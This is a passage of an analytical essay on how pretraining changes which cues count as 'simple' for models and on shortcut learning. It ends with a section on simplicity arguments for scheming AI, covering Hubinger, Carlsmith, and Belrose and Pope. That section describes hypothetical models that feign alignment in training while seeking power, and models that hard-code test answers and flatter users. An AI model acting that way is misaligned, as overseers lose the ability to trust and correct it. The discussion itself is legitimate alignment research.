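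That is a strong result for such a simple formula, but as with Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts, the measure comes from the same kind of network whose choices it predicts. The experiment therefore shows only that you can predict what a network will do with several cues together from how quickly it learns each one alone. The networks also moved gradually from one feature to the other, while the rule predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute the difference to hybrid solutions that use some of each feature, which their set of candidates leaves out.

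All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already absorbed structure about the world, which lowers the description length of the robust hypothesis and lets the model reach it with less data. The present argument depends on this claim, but their experiment doesn't test it.

### When more data leads to a worse cue

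The second scenario reverses the usual order, making the digit's shape the simple cue. Shape gives the right label 85% of the time, because the researchers flipped some labels at random. Colour alone doesn't predict the label, because red goes with large digits in half the pictures and with small digits in the other half. But each picture also has a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down its right-hand edge, that shows which half it belongs to. A network that uses both the watermark and the colour can predict every label correctly, even where a flipped label contradicts the digit.

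To use the watermark, a network has to memorize 100 patterns, 50 for each half. This makes the combined cue complex, but the digit rule needs about 0.61 extra bits to encode each label. With enough examples, those extra bits add up to more than the bits needed to memorize the patterns. As predicted, the networks relied mainly on the digits at intermediate training-set sizes and then switched to the watermark. Using more patterns should delay the switch by making the cue more complex, and noisier digits should make the switch happen earlier.

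The watermark is a shortcut because it fails on pictures from sources with different patterns. It is also more complex than the intended feature, so the preference for simplicity here protects the network from relying on it. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can have the same effect. Ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem, since a network that uses the watermark does better on new pictures from the same source.

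Under this rule, more data favours whichever hypothesis best predicts the training labels, whether or not it is the one the designers wanted. More data therefore does not necessarily cure shortcut learning.

### Smaller gaps, reversed gaps and more counterexamples

According to the crossover formula, a model can come to rely less on a shortcut for three reasons, and each leads to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

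The gap in length may shrink without closing, as in the invented example. The shortcut is then still the simpler rule, so the model still needs counterexamples, but fewer of them. Tu and colleagues' results seem to fit this case, since their pretrained models lost most of their advantage when they removed the counterexamples from the fine-tuning data.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, test almost the same two quantities. They hypothesize that a model's use of a feature depends on how many bits are needed to extract it and on how often the training data contradicts the competing cue. In a synthetic task, small networks without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the number 2 appeared in the sequence. The intended feature was sometimes about as easy (whether the number 1 appeared) and sometimes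 much harder (whether the first and last numbers were the same).

Lovering and colleagues' prequential measure gave description lengths of about 360 bits for the shortcut, 290 for the easy feature and 398,000 for the hard feature. In one version of the test, 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. Under the selection rule, those 200 examples add roughly 2,100 bits to the shortcut's total. That is more than enough to favor the easy feature, whose description is no longer than the shortcut's, and the networks learned it with no errors. It is far too little to favor the hard feature, which the networks failed to adopt even with many more counterexamples. However, 398,000 bits is not a sensible description length, because listing all the labels would take only 200,000. Lovering and colleagues attribute such values to overfitting, so they are better read as a ranking.

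*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models that learn from rewards also favor features that are easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is, meaning roughly how easily a network can pick it up. Deep nonlinear networks favored the more available feature even when a statistically ideal classifier would not have.

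*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a toy model of how pretraining might close the gap. Its inputs contain an easy cue and a harder one, and a network can reach full accuracy only by giving the harder cue more weight. Without pretraining, the weights on the easy cue grow faster at first, and the network has to undo this later. The researchers then pretrain the first layer to predict the easy cue from the harder one, much as language models learn to fill in missing words. During fine-tuning, the weights on the easy cue then stop growing after a few steps, and the network converges sooner.

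A larger gap in D, usually caused by more counterexamples, can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. If the shortcut in the invented example were wrong on 5% of examples, as the background is in Waterbirds, it would need 0.29 bits per label instead of 0.1. The crossover would fall to about 15,700 examples without pretraining and about 1,050 with it. But the number of counterexamples is a property of the dataset, so it can't explain why a larger model does better than a smaller one on the same data.

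D also depends on the accuracy of the intended feature, which can differ between models. Suppose a small pretrained network recognizes water birds with a 4% error rate and a large one with 1%, while the background gives the wrong label 5% of the time. Using the bird instead of the background then saves the small network 0.04 bits per label and the large one 0.21. With the same 300-bit gap in description length, the crossover sizes would be about 6,800 and 1,460. A better detector could therefore reduce shortcut use even if its description were as long as a worse one's.

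Finally, the gap in length may reverse. If the intended feature takes 250 bits for a pretrained model and the shortcut takes 300, the model prefers the intended feature from the first example, so there is no crossover. A heavier weight on L then makes the model less likely to use the shortcut, so shortcut use would fall as simplicity bias grows, without any compensating effect.

### Shortcuts without counterexamples

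When the shortcut is perfectly predictive, a reversed gap is the only one of these changes that helps. If the intended feature is perfectly predictive too, D(s) and D(t) are both zero, and the rule reduces to choosing the smaller L, no matter how many examples there are. Narrowing the gap doesn't help, because the rule still selects the shortcut even if its L is smaller by 1 bit instead of 4,500. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this case as minimum description length learning, in which the learner takes the shortest rule consistent with the data. Most of Shah and colleagues' datasets had several perfectly predictive features, and their networks, which had no pretraining, ignored all but the simplest.

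There is some direct evidence on whether pretraining can reverse the gap. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, made 20 classification tasks in which a surface cue and a linguistic cue both predict the label perfectly. The surface cue might be whether a sentence contains the word "the", and the linguistic cue whether its main verb ends in "-ing". They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, as well as the public base version, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words. They then tested each model on sentences where the two cues disagree.

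Nearly all the models could learn either kind of cue when it was the only one available. Given both, every model except the public one clearly preferred the surface cue. The public model often chose the linguistic cue, and usually did when the competing cue was the presence of "the", even though it had seen no counterexample. A pure preference for simplicity measured on raw text could not produce that, because checking for one word is about as short as a program on strings can be, while finding the main verb needs a grammar.

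They then replaced a small part of the 10,000 training examples with counterexamples to the surface cue. The more pretraining a model had, the fewer counterexamples it needed to switch to the linguistic rule. We can use the selection rule to turn these thresholds into rough estimates of how much longer the linguistic rule is than the surface cue. If the surface cue is wrong on a share q of the examples, encoding its errors takes 10,000 × H(q) bits in total, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A model switches when this total exceeds the difference in length.

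| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed for the switch | Implied gap in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete even at 1% | More than about 810 bits |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | About 290 to 810 bits |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | About 110 to 290 bits |
| 30 billion | Partway through the switch at 0% | Near zero, with either sign depending on the cues |

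These are gaps multiplied by the weight the model puts on L, since counterexamples can't separate the two. The researchers also chose smaller models for the smaller collections of text, so the table doesn't separate the effect of pretraining data from that of model size. The sentences came from templates, so they are far more uniform than natural text. With those reservations, the gap shrinks steadily as pretraining data increases, and it seems to reverse for some pairs of cues at the largest amounts.

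The preference did not reverse for every surface feature. Every version of the model strongly preferred to go by whether a sentence was in title case rather than by the linguistic rules, but none showed much tendency to use sentence length. Both features are easy to compute from the raw string, so it is hard to see how raw-input complexity could explain the difference.

The results are also evidence against assigning equal 12-bit names. Models with little pretraining had learned both kinds of cue and still chose the surface one, so having a detector for the intended feature isn't enough to make it simple. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that further pretraining mostly teaches a model which features matter. In coding terms, pretraining first adds an entry to the list and only later gives it a short name. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) found a similar lag.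 A model can learn most of the linguistic features tested from about 100 million words, but good performance on language-understanding tasks takes far more.

### Which premise fails

The findings seem to conflict because shortcuts are assumed to be simpler than intended features. This is usually true when complexity is measured over raw inputs. When it is measured relative to a pretrained model's representation, some shortcuts are no simpler than the intended feature, and others are simpler by a much smaller margin. The inference that larger models should rely more on shortcuts depends on this margin staying the same as models grow. If the margin shrinks faster than the preference for simplicity strengthens, larger models will rely on the shortcut less, and both findings can be correct.

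The conflict should return whenever model size grows but the margin doesn't shrink. Sagawa and colleagues tested such a case by enlarging only the classifier on top of a frozen network, and their larger models relied more on the background. The conflict should also return if the intended feature is unlike anything in the pretraining data. A larger model would then have no shorter description of that feature, and a stronger preference for simplicity would only push the crossover further away.

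A perfectly predictive shortcut that still has the shorter description is a worse problem, because more data of the same kind will not remove the model's preference for it. Capitalization was such a cue for every RoBERTa model that Warstadt and colleagues tested. If a larger model also puts more weight on L, it will choose such a cue more consistently than a smaller model.

Pretraining can also shorten the description of a shortcut. It probably wouldn't make the watermarks in Marty and colleagues' pictures much easier to learn, because they were random patterns. But a model that can already read has to learn very little to use a photographer's logo or a hospital's name printed on a scan. Suppose, as another invented example, that without pretraining a logo takes 6,000 more bits to describe than the intended feature but saves 0.6 bits per label. A network would then need 10,000 examples before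 it switched to the logo. If pretraining cut the difference to 600 bits, it would need only 1,000.

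## Measuring how pretraining changes what is simple for a model

We can use the crossover formula to predict what a model will learn only if we can find the lengths of both rules before fine-tuning. The lengths in the logo and water-bird examples were invented. Researchers have measured related quantities in real pretrained models, but mostly for whole tasks, whereas the argument is about two cues that compete within one task.

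### How many numbers a task needs

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest number of parameters that training must adjust for a pretrained model to reach a set level of performance on it. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured it for the language models of the time.

The procedure starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. Suppose the tuned model gets 85% of the test examples right. The standard is 90% of that score, or 76.5%. The researcher then picks a small number d, say 200, and draws a random rule P that turns any list of d numbers into a change to all of the model's millions of parameters:

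θ = θ₀ + P(z).

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters and z for the list of d numbers. P stays fixed, z starts at zero, and training adjusts only z. If the model reaches 76.5%, then 200 numbers are enough and the researcher tries fewer. The smallest d that works is the estimate. It is an upper limit because a better P might work with fewer numbers.

Searching along random directions works when good solutions are plentiful. In a three-dimensional space, a random line through the starting point will almost always meet a plane of solutions but almost always miss a line of solutions. A random plane through the starting point will usually meet either. So the fewer constraints a task places on the parameters, the fewer random directions the search needs.

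Aghajanyan and colleagues used two tasks in which a model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. The researchers ran a plain version of the procedure and one that reserves a few of the d numbers to control how much each layer changes.

| Model | MRPC, with layer scaling | MRPC, plain | QQP, with layer scaling | QQP, plain |
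|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

With layer scaling, the larger version needed fewer numbers every time. On MRPC, RoBERTa-Large needed less than a quarter as many as RoBERTa-Base. On QQP the drop was small, from 896 to 774, which is only about two steps of the search because the researchers tried 100 values of d spaced about 7% apart. With the plain procedure, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base on MRPC.

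Pretraining seems to matter at least as much as size. With layer scaling, RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on far more text than BERT, needed fewer numbers than even BERT-Large.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining did not use the tasks' datasets. Because the model's size stayed the same, this is better evidence that pretraining shortens descriptions than the comparison between models is. Easy tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, had a lower dimension than hard ones at every stage.

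To study the effect of size, they compared over a dozen published models from eight families and found that models with more parameters generally had a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC and other datasets. They note that it would be best to fix the pretraining method and vary only the size, but training that many models wasn't feasible for them. The trend across published models therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of training text and method.

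"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets the intrinsic dimension d as the minimum description length of a task relative to the pretrained model. A receiver who has the pretrained weights θ₀ and the random seed that generates the projection P needs only the d numbers in z to rebuild the tuned model. At the usual 32 bits per number, RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers for MRPC take 6,624 bits. But the training set has only about 3,700 labels, which could be listed in at most 3,700 bits. Storing the 207 numbers at lower precision might work just as well, but the paper does not determine how low the precision could go. Intrinsic dimension is therefore safer for ranking tasks and models than for counting bits.

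The larger limitation here is that the measurements cover whole tasks and never compare a shortcut with an intended feature. A network can meet the 90% standard without using the intended feature. On Waterbirds, the fully trained ResNet50 scored 97.3% on average, so the standard would be 87.6%, and the background rule scores 95%. The smallest d that passes might therefore belong to a network that detects only water, and a lower d in a larger model might mean that the shortcut had become easier to state. The same could happen on QQP, which appears to be the paraphrase dataset in which Tu and colleagues counted only 247 counterexamples.

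### Eliciting and teaching

Excess description length directly measures, in bits, how much a network learns from its training labels. Donoway and colleagues developed it to distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* an ability the pretrained model already has from fine-tuning that *teaches* one it lacks. The model's score before fine-tuning may not show which is happening, because a model can have an ability and still fail a test by misunderstanding the task. For example, a model might reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "a simple addition problem". One example with the answer "4" is enough to show what kind of answer is wanted.

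They propose to distinguish the cases by how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, most of the effect comes from the first few examples, and the excess per example falls steadily. When it teaches one, the excess per example may rise first. Suppose a task involves ten concepts and the model has to see an example of each before it can do the task. With random examples, this takes about 29 on average. After five examples, the model has used many bits on labels, but it would need nearly as many for five new ones, so the excess is small. After 30, it would need few bits for new labels, so most of the bits it used earlier count toward the excess.

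The companion experimental paper, *Bits That Count*, tests this on several families of language models and on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits, often from a single example, could unlock a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. Donoway and colleagues, previewing the results, report both patterns in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion. With randomly shuffled labels, the excess fell to nearly zero, as in the coin-flip example.

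One of these experiments is closely relevant to the idea that earlier learning shortens later descriptions. The researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured a task that needed it. The task now required roughly 10 to 100 times less information and behaved like one that fine-tuning elicits. The researchers changed what the models knew, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues could only compare models that already differed.

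Neither paper measures competing cues, and a small excess doesn't show which rule the model has learned. Donoway and colleagues stress that the measure captures any improvement in prediction, including from exploiting statistical regularities, so a few bits might elicit a shortcut. The measure is also insensitive to rules that matter only in rare cases. If a rule saves Δ bits on a share π of the examples, it improves the average by π × Δ bits per example. Learning to handle counterexamples that make up 1% of the data, and saving 4 bits on each, improves the average by only 0.04 bits.

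### Two cues, one at a time

Lovering and colleagues measured the cues separately and extended their synthetic test to pretrained language models, which had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the intended feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample because it has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. The researchers built 20 such datasets from three grammatical phenomena and several surface cues, including sentence length and the presence of particular words.

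To find the code length of the shortcut, they trained a model to tell counterexamples from sentences with neither property, since only the shortcut separates the two. For the intended feature, they trained it to tell counterexamples from sentences with both properties, since only the intended feature separates those. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on 2,000 sentences, varying the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which the model was practically perfect.

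The longer the shortcut's code was relative to the intended feature's, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The table gives the rank correlation between this ratio of code lengths and the rate of counterexamples required, where −1 would mean that a higher ratio always went with a lower rate across the 20 datasets.

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
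| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The length of the intended feature's code was a poor predictor by itself, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48. The crossover formula implies this, since the switch depends on the gap between the two lengths. When the intended feature had the clearly shorter code, the pretrained models relied on it even without counterexamples. So in some cases pretraining has reversed the gap, and the researchers measured the reversal separately from the choice it was supposed to predict.

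The 20 datasets are variations on three phenomena, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 unrelated datasets would. A rank correlation also tests only the order of the datasets, while the selection rule predicts the counterexample rate at which the model should switch. With 2,000 training sentences, 1% counterexamples add about 160 bits to the shortcut's total and 5% add about 570, so a gap of 300 bits should put the switch between those rates. Lovering and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they note that they haven't shown that a shorter code causes a model to use a feature.

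The large variation in code length between models is more worrying for a claim about model size. For one grammatical feature, code lengths run from 21 bits in one model to 2,921 in another. Yet BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did about equally well after fine-tuning. T5 needed more counterexamples, possibly because the researchers attached a different kind of classifier to it. All the correlations compare datasets within one model, so they give little assurance that a difference in code length between a small model and a large one would predict a difference in behaviour.

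### Features that models have but do not use

Warstadt and colleagues report the evidence that is hardest for the account to explain. Their models could recognize grammatical features long before they preferred them to surface cues. To check what the models could recognize, they fine-tuned them on tasks with only one usable cue, then tested them on sentences from different templates, so that memorizing the training sentences would not help. Most models were nearly perfect on most features, even after pretraining on only a million words. Recognizing whether a sentence contains an adjective took about 100 million words, as did telling "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep", which have different grammatical structures.

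A consistent preference for grammatical features took more than a billion words of pretraining text, over ten times as much as it took to learn the slowest features and over a thousand times as much as the fastest.

This delay rules out the simplest version of the account, in which a rule becomes short as soon as a model has the feature the rule uses. There are several ways to defend a more careful version.

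One reply is that the tests of single cues measured accuracy, which can hide large differences in code length. Rules that take 10 bits and 1,000 bits to learn can both score 100% after thousands of labelled sentences. In the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, BERT scored above 99% on every grammatical feature when tested on it alone, although its code lengths for them ranged from 93 to 443 bits. They suggest that a model has encoded a feature sufficiently only when the feature is as available to it as the surface properties of the text. On this view, the grammatical features' codes were still getting shorter during the long delay that Warstadt and colleagues found. Anyone could check this with the 12 models that Warstadt and colleagues trained and released.

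The delay may also come partly from how they selected the features. In early trials they dropped several features that their models did not encode, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the public RoBERTa could learn. Models might start to prefer a feature like that much sooner after learning to recognize it. The remaining features are ones that models learn early, so the selection makes the delay look longer, but it can't explain why there is a delay at all.

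The last reply is a larger concession. It builds on Warstadt and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining also teaches a model which features matter. If only rules that use those features are short, representation-relative complexity becomes harder to measure. A researcher could no longer estimate it by listing the features a network contains, and might be tempted to infer it from the network's choices.

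### The charge of circularity

A theory that calls whatever a model picks simple has a serious problem, because it fits every possible result and so can't predict any of them. If a model relies on the bird, a defender of the theory can say that the bird's shape was simple for that model, and if it relies on the background, that the background was. The gaps in bits worked out earlier from Warstadt and colleagues' counterexample thresholds have the same problem. They are the models' choices converted into bits, so they can't also be evidence that the bits explain the choices.

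The remedy is to measure the lengths in separate training runs before the model makes its choice, and to accept that the prediction might fail. Lovering and colleagues did this for pretrained models, and Marty and colleagues for small networks on coloured digits. Because the lengths come from training the same kind of network on each cue alone, these tests can't show that networks choose the rule that is simpler in a sense independent of learning. But the predictions could have failed, since the cues might interact when both are present.

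A stronger test would be to change what a model knows, leave the fine-tuning data alone, and predict how far the crossover will move. The multiplication experiment did something similar for a whole task. For competing cues, Lovering and colleagues suggest first training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing sentences, to make a grammatical feature easier to extract. If this shortened the feature's code by 200 bits without affecting the shortcut's, the model should need correspondingly fewer counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found that training on related datasets helped with misleading paraphrases, which is consistent with this prediction, but they did not measure code lengths.

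### How probes can mislead

A researcher could also try to avoid circularity by measuring the code length of a probe, a classifier trained on a frozen network's features, instead of fine-tuning the network. But *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that probing has attracted extensive criticism as a way to quantify what a network's representations contain.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* shows one reason to be cautious about inferring what a network has learned from plots of its activity. The researchers trained a small network to report two features of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The trained network reported both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation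 in activity in its last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions in which activity varied most showed two clusters that corresponded entirely to the easy feature. Someone looking only at that plot would conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

A probe can also mislead by succeeding when the network has learned nothing. In an untrained version of the network, a linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy because the feature was simple to compute from the inputs.

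When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the difference in variation shrank. It disappeared when they also counted every way the network might represent the four relevant inputs. Two pretrained models with the same abilities could therefore give different code lengths if they acquired those abilities in a different order.

Probes can still help answer this question, because a weakly represented feature may be harder for fine-tuning to use. But Ghosal and Li's linear classifiers on frozen features did far worse than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can strengthen a weak feature, so a probe may overstate the rule's code length for a network whose parameters can all change. Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by training all the parameters when they measured code lengths. It is therefore better to measure a cue with the training method whose outcome the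 researcher wants to predict.

Probes may also be too coarse to detect modest differences between models. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) measured the code length of phrase structure in versions of CoVe, a pretrained text encoder. Better versions generally had shorter codes, but versions with cross-entropy losses from 1.9 to 2.5 had codes of indistinguishable length. Comparing two neighbouring model sizes could therefore show no difference even if the account is right.

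### An experiment that would decide the matter

The existing studies each supply part of what the account needs.

| Study | Quantity measured | Competing cues measured separately? | Compares model sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | No | Yes, but pretraining differs |
| *Bits That Count* | Excess description length | No | Yes |
| Lovering and colleagues | Prequential code length | Yes | No |
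| Warstadt and colleagues | Accuracy on each cue | Yes | Only together with the amount of text |
| Marty and colleagues | Prequential code length | Yes | No, and without pretraining |

A decisive experiment would combine them. It would use one family of models that differ only in size and another that differ only in the amount of pretraining data, to show which factor matters. For each model, the researchers would measure the code lengths of a shortcut and an intended feature, using data in which only one of them predicts the label. They would also measure how accurately the model can use each cue, since the crossover size depends on that too. They would then calculate each model's crossover size and publish the predictions before fine-tuning fresh copies on data containing both cues, with varying numbers of examples and counterexamples.

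Suppose, as an invented example, that the shortcut takes 0.1 extra bits per label for both a small and a large model. The small model needs 1,200 bits for the intended feature and 200 for the shortcut, a gap of 1,000 bits, so it should switch to the intended feature at 10,000 examples. The large model needs 350 and 150, a gap of 200 bits, so it should switch at 2,000. If it does, and the prediction also holds for other sizes and cues, that is evidence for the account. If both models have the same gap and the large one still switches earlier, something other than description length is responsible. If the gap shrinks but the switch doesn't move, code lengths measured on one cue at a time are of little use for predicting what happens when two cues compete.

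Predictions of shortcut use based on code lengths should also be more accurate than predictions based only on model size or ordinary test accuracy. Otherwise, measuring code lengths adds nothing to the forecast. The best test cases are those where the two kinds of prediction disagree, such as a cue that gets no easier to learn as models grow. Capitalization would be a good candidate because it was a strong cue for all of Warstadt and colleagues' models.

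Apart from pretraining, the experiment wouldn't need an unusual amount of computation. With six model sizes, 20 pairs of cues, three random seeds, and ten training runs for each code length, measuring both cues takes 7,200 short runs. Testing seven rates of counterexamples at a single dataset size takes another 2,520. For comparison, Warstadt and colleagues ran 3,471 fine-tuning runs in 2020. The design could also extend beyond labelled examples, because *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* already applies Lovering and colleagues' notion of extractability to models that learn from rewards.

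Even a clean success would leave open whether larger models have a stronger preference for simplicity, because a code length measured on the model itself already includes any such preference. If a learner starts out giving a complex rule a probability of 1 in 16, it takes 4 bits to learn that rule. With a preference for simplicity twice as strong, it would start at 1 in 256 and take 8 bits. The code length alone doesn't show whether the rule is longer or the preference is stronger. Researchers would need a second measure of length that doesn't depend on how fast the model learns, and the lists of features that sparse autoencoders extract might provide one. If the bits needed to learn a rule grew with model size relative to the bits needed to state it in terms of those features, the preference would be getting stronger.

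## Which kind of simplicity bears on the goals a model acquires

Counterexamples can show whether a network uses the bird or the background to classify an image, but goals are harder to tell apart. A model that wants to do its task well and a model that is scheming can behave identically throughout training. When they do, the selection rule L(h) + N × D(h) reduces to comparing the lengths of the two goals, as it does for two perfectly predictive cues.

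*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post on AI motivations, describes three kinds of motivation that could come through training in this way. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely tied to it. A *schemer* wants long-term power for almost any purpose and earns reward as a means. A *kludge* has a patchwork of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users. All three would exploit a badly designed reward where that scores better, but they could act very differently in deployment. A forecaster who uses simplicity to predict which of them training will produce has to say what makes one simpler than another.

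### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, complains that discussions of scheming are often vague about this, and he separates three notions.

*Re-writing simplicity*, the notion Hubinger uses, is measured by the length of the program you would get by translating the algorithm in a network's weights into another language, such as Python. As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the language changes this length by at most a constant. Carlsmith is unsure when the constant matters, but it probably does for goals, because the programs for different goals may differ in length by much less than the constant.

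*Parameter simplicity* is the number of parameters the network itself uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this notion because it avoids the arbitrary translation and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. He leaves open how to measure it.

*Trivial simplicity* means calling a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability. Suppose half the people in a town are men and one in sixteen is a man with brown hair and a dog. "The murderer is a man" then takes 1 bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes 4. Carlsmith thinks this usage confuses the debate. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simple by some independent measure are more probable. If "simple" just means "probable", the claim is true by definition.

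The same worry applies to the Levin bound, the theory behind Scimeca and colleagues' account of shortcuts, on which random parameters rarely produce complex functions. Carlsmith suspects that this result may be nearly trivial, because one can build a code from the distribution over random parameters that gives short code words to the functions that come up often. Frequent functions are then simple by construction, whatever the distribution. He finds more substance in experiments that scored functions by how well their outputs compress, in which the compressible functions came up more often.

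The code lengths that Lovering and colleagues measured are a borderline case because they are close to a model's own prior probability for a rule but were measured independently of the choices they were meant to predict. The debate about goals has mostly had to rely on estimates.

### The argument step by step

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the simplicity argument for expecting scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment. He borrows an analogy in which three people follow the Bible for different reasons. Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. Pascal cares about something else but expects punishment if he disobeys. Christ corresponds to a model with the intended goal built in, Luther to a model whose goal is to do whatever the designers want, and Pascal to a model with an unrelated long-term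 goal that gives it a reason to comply.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Training will eventually be varied enough that any model which does well must understand what its designers want. Hubinger's example is an agent that learned to run to the right because the gold coin was always at that end of the level. Moving the coin during training would correct it.
2. Models of all three kinds then behave alike in training, so the data can't decide between them.
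3. The preferences of the training process decide, and they favour algorithms with short code.
4. All three kinds need the same knowledge of the world and the same machinery for planning, so their code differs only in the part that states the goal.
5. A model like Christ needs code for the whole intended goal, and a model like Luther needs code that picks out the designers' wishes correctly in every case. A model like Pascal can have any long-term goal, so the simplest one will do.
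6. If the intended goal is complicated enough, the shortest code therefore belongs to a schemer.

Hubinger concludes that training will produce schemers by default, and he adds that the size of their lead in bits matters a great deal. If developers are "10 bits underwater", a modest change to training might be enough, but a deficit of 10,000 bits might require them to rebuild the training process.

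Step 3 assumes that training ends up at much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly toward this view, and has a separate argument for the case where the route matters. Carlsmith doubts step 4 because a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, which may need extra parameters. Hubinger thinks this reasoning makes a schemer slower to run without making its code longer. He concedes that a preference for fast algorithms would count against schemers, but expects developers to move away from such a preference. His evidence comes from double descent, where the smallest network that fits its training data tends to do worst on new data.

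### Counting the ways to be a schemer

A related argument is that many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training is more likely to produce one. This argument doesn't depend on how simple the goals are. Carlsmith separates it from the simplicity argument, which adds that having many goals to choose from makes it easier to find a simple one.

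Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and in one experiment a network learned addition from 992 of them. The functions that get those 992 right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add. By the logic of counting, networks should almost never learn to add, yet they do. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome equal probability and so gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes.

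They have two replies to the simplicity version. The first is that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then calling schemers simple is just another way of calling them likely. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. The second is another parody. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same output, so a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting.

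The second parody doesn't work. Carlsmith objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function seems far from simple, and the two-part code supports his objection. Each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums, so listing 992 answers as exceptions to a constant rule takes about 14,200 bits, far more than a program for addition needs.

Carlsmith illustrates reasoning by counting with Bob, who ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, it is reasonable to assign a high probability to his having chosen a Chinese one. Learning that Bob once played golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses wouldn't change that probability much. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favors would override the count. But a leading explanation of why networks don't overfit is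 that they favor simple functions, so the question of whether a schemer is simple returns.

A comment under the essay, apparently by Hubinger, gives a more careful version of the count. Suppose we draw a program one random bit at a time, and it takes *a* bits to specify the intended goal, *l* bits to specify that the model has some long-term goal, and *b* more to say which one. A random string begins with the code for the intended goal with probability 2^(−a), and with the code for "some long-term goal" with probability 2^(−l). In the second case, whatever bits come next will pick out one goal or another, so *b* doesn't affect the probability of the whole group. With invented values of a = 30, l = 20 and b = 25, each schemer takes 45 bits to specify and the aligned model takes 30, but schemers as a group are 2^10, or about 1,000, times as probable as the aligned model.

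So a preference for short programs can favour schemers even if the simplest goal is the intended one. This result depends on *l* being small, which the comment assumes without argument. The response in the thread is that random programs are a poor model of neural networks, and that giving short programs exponentially more probability is a substantive assumption, whatever one calls it.

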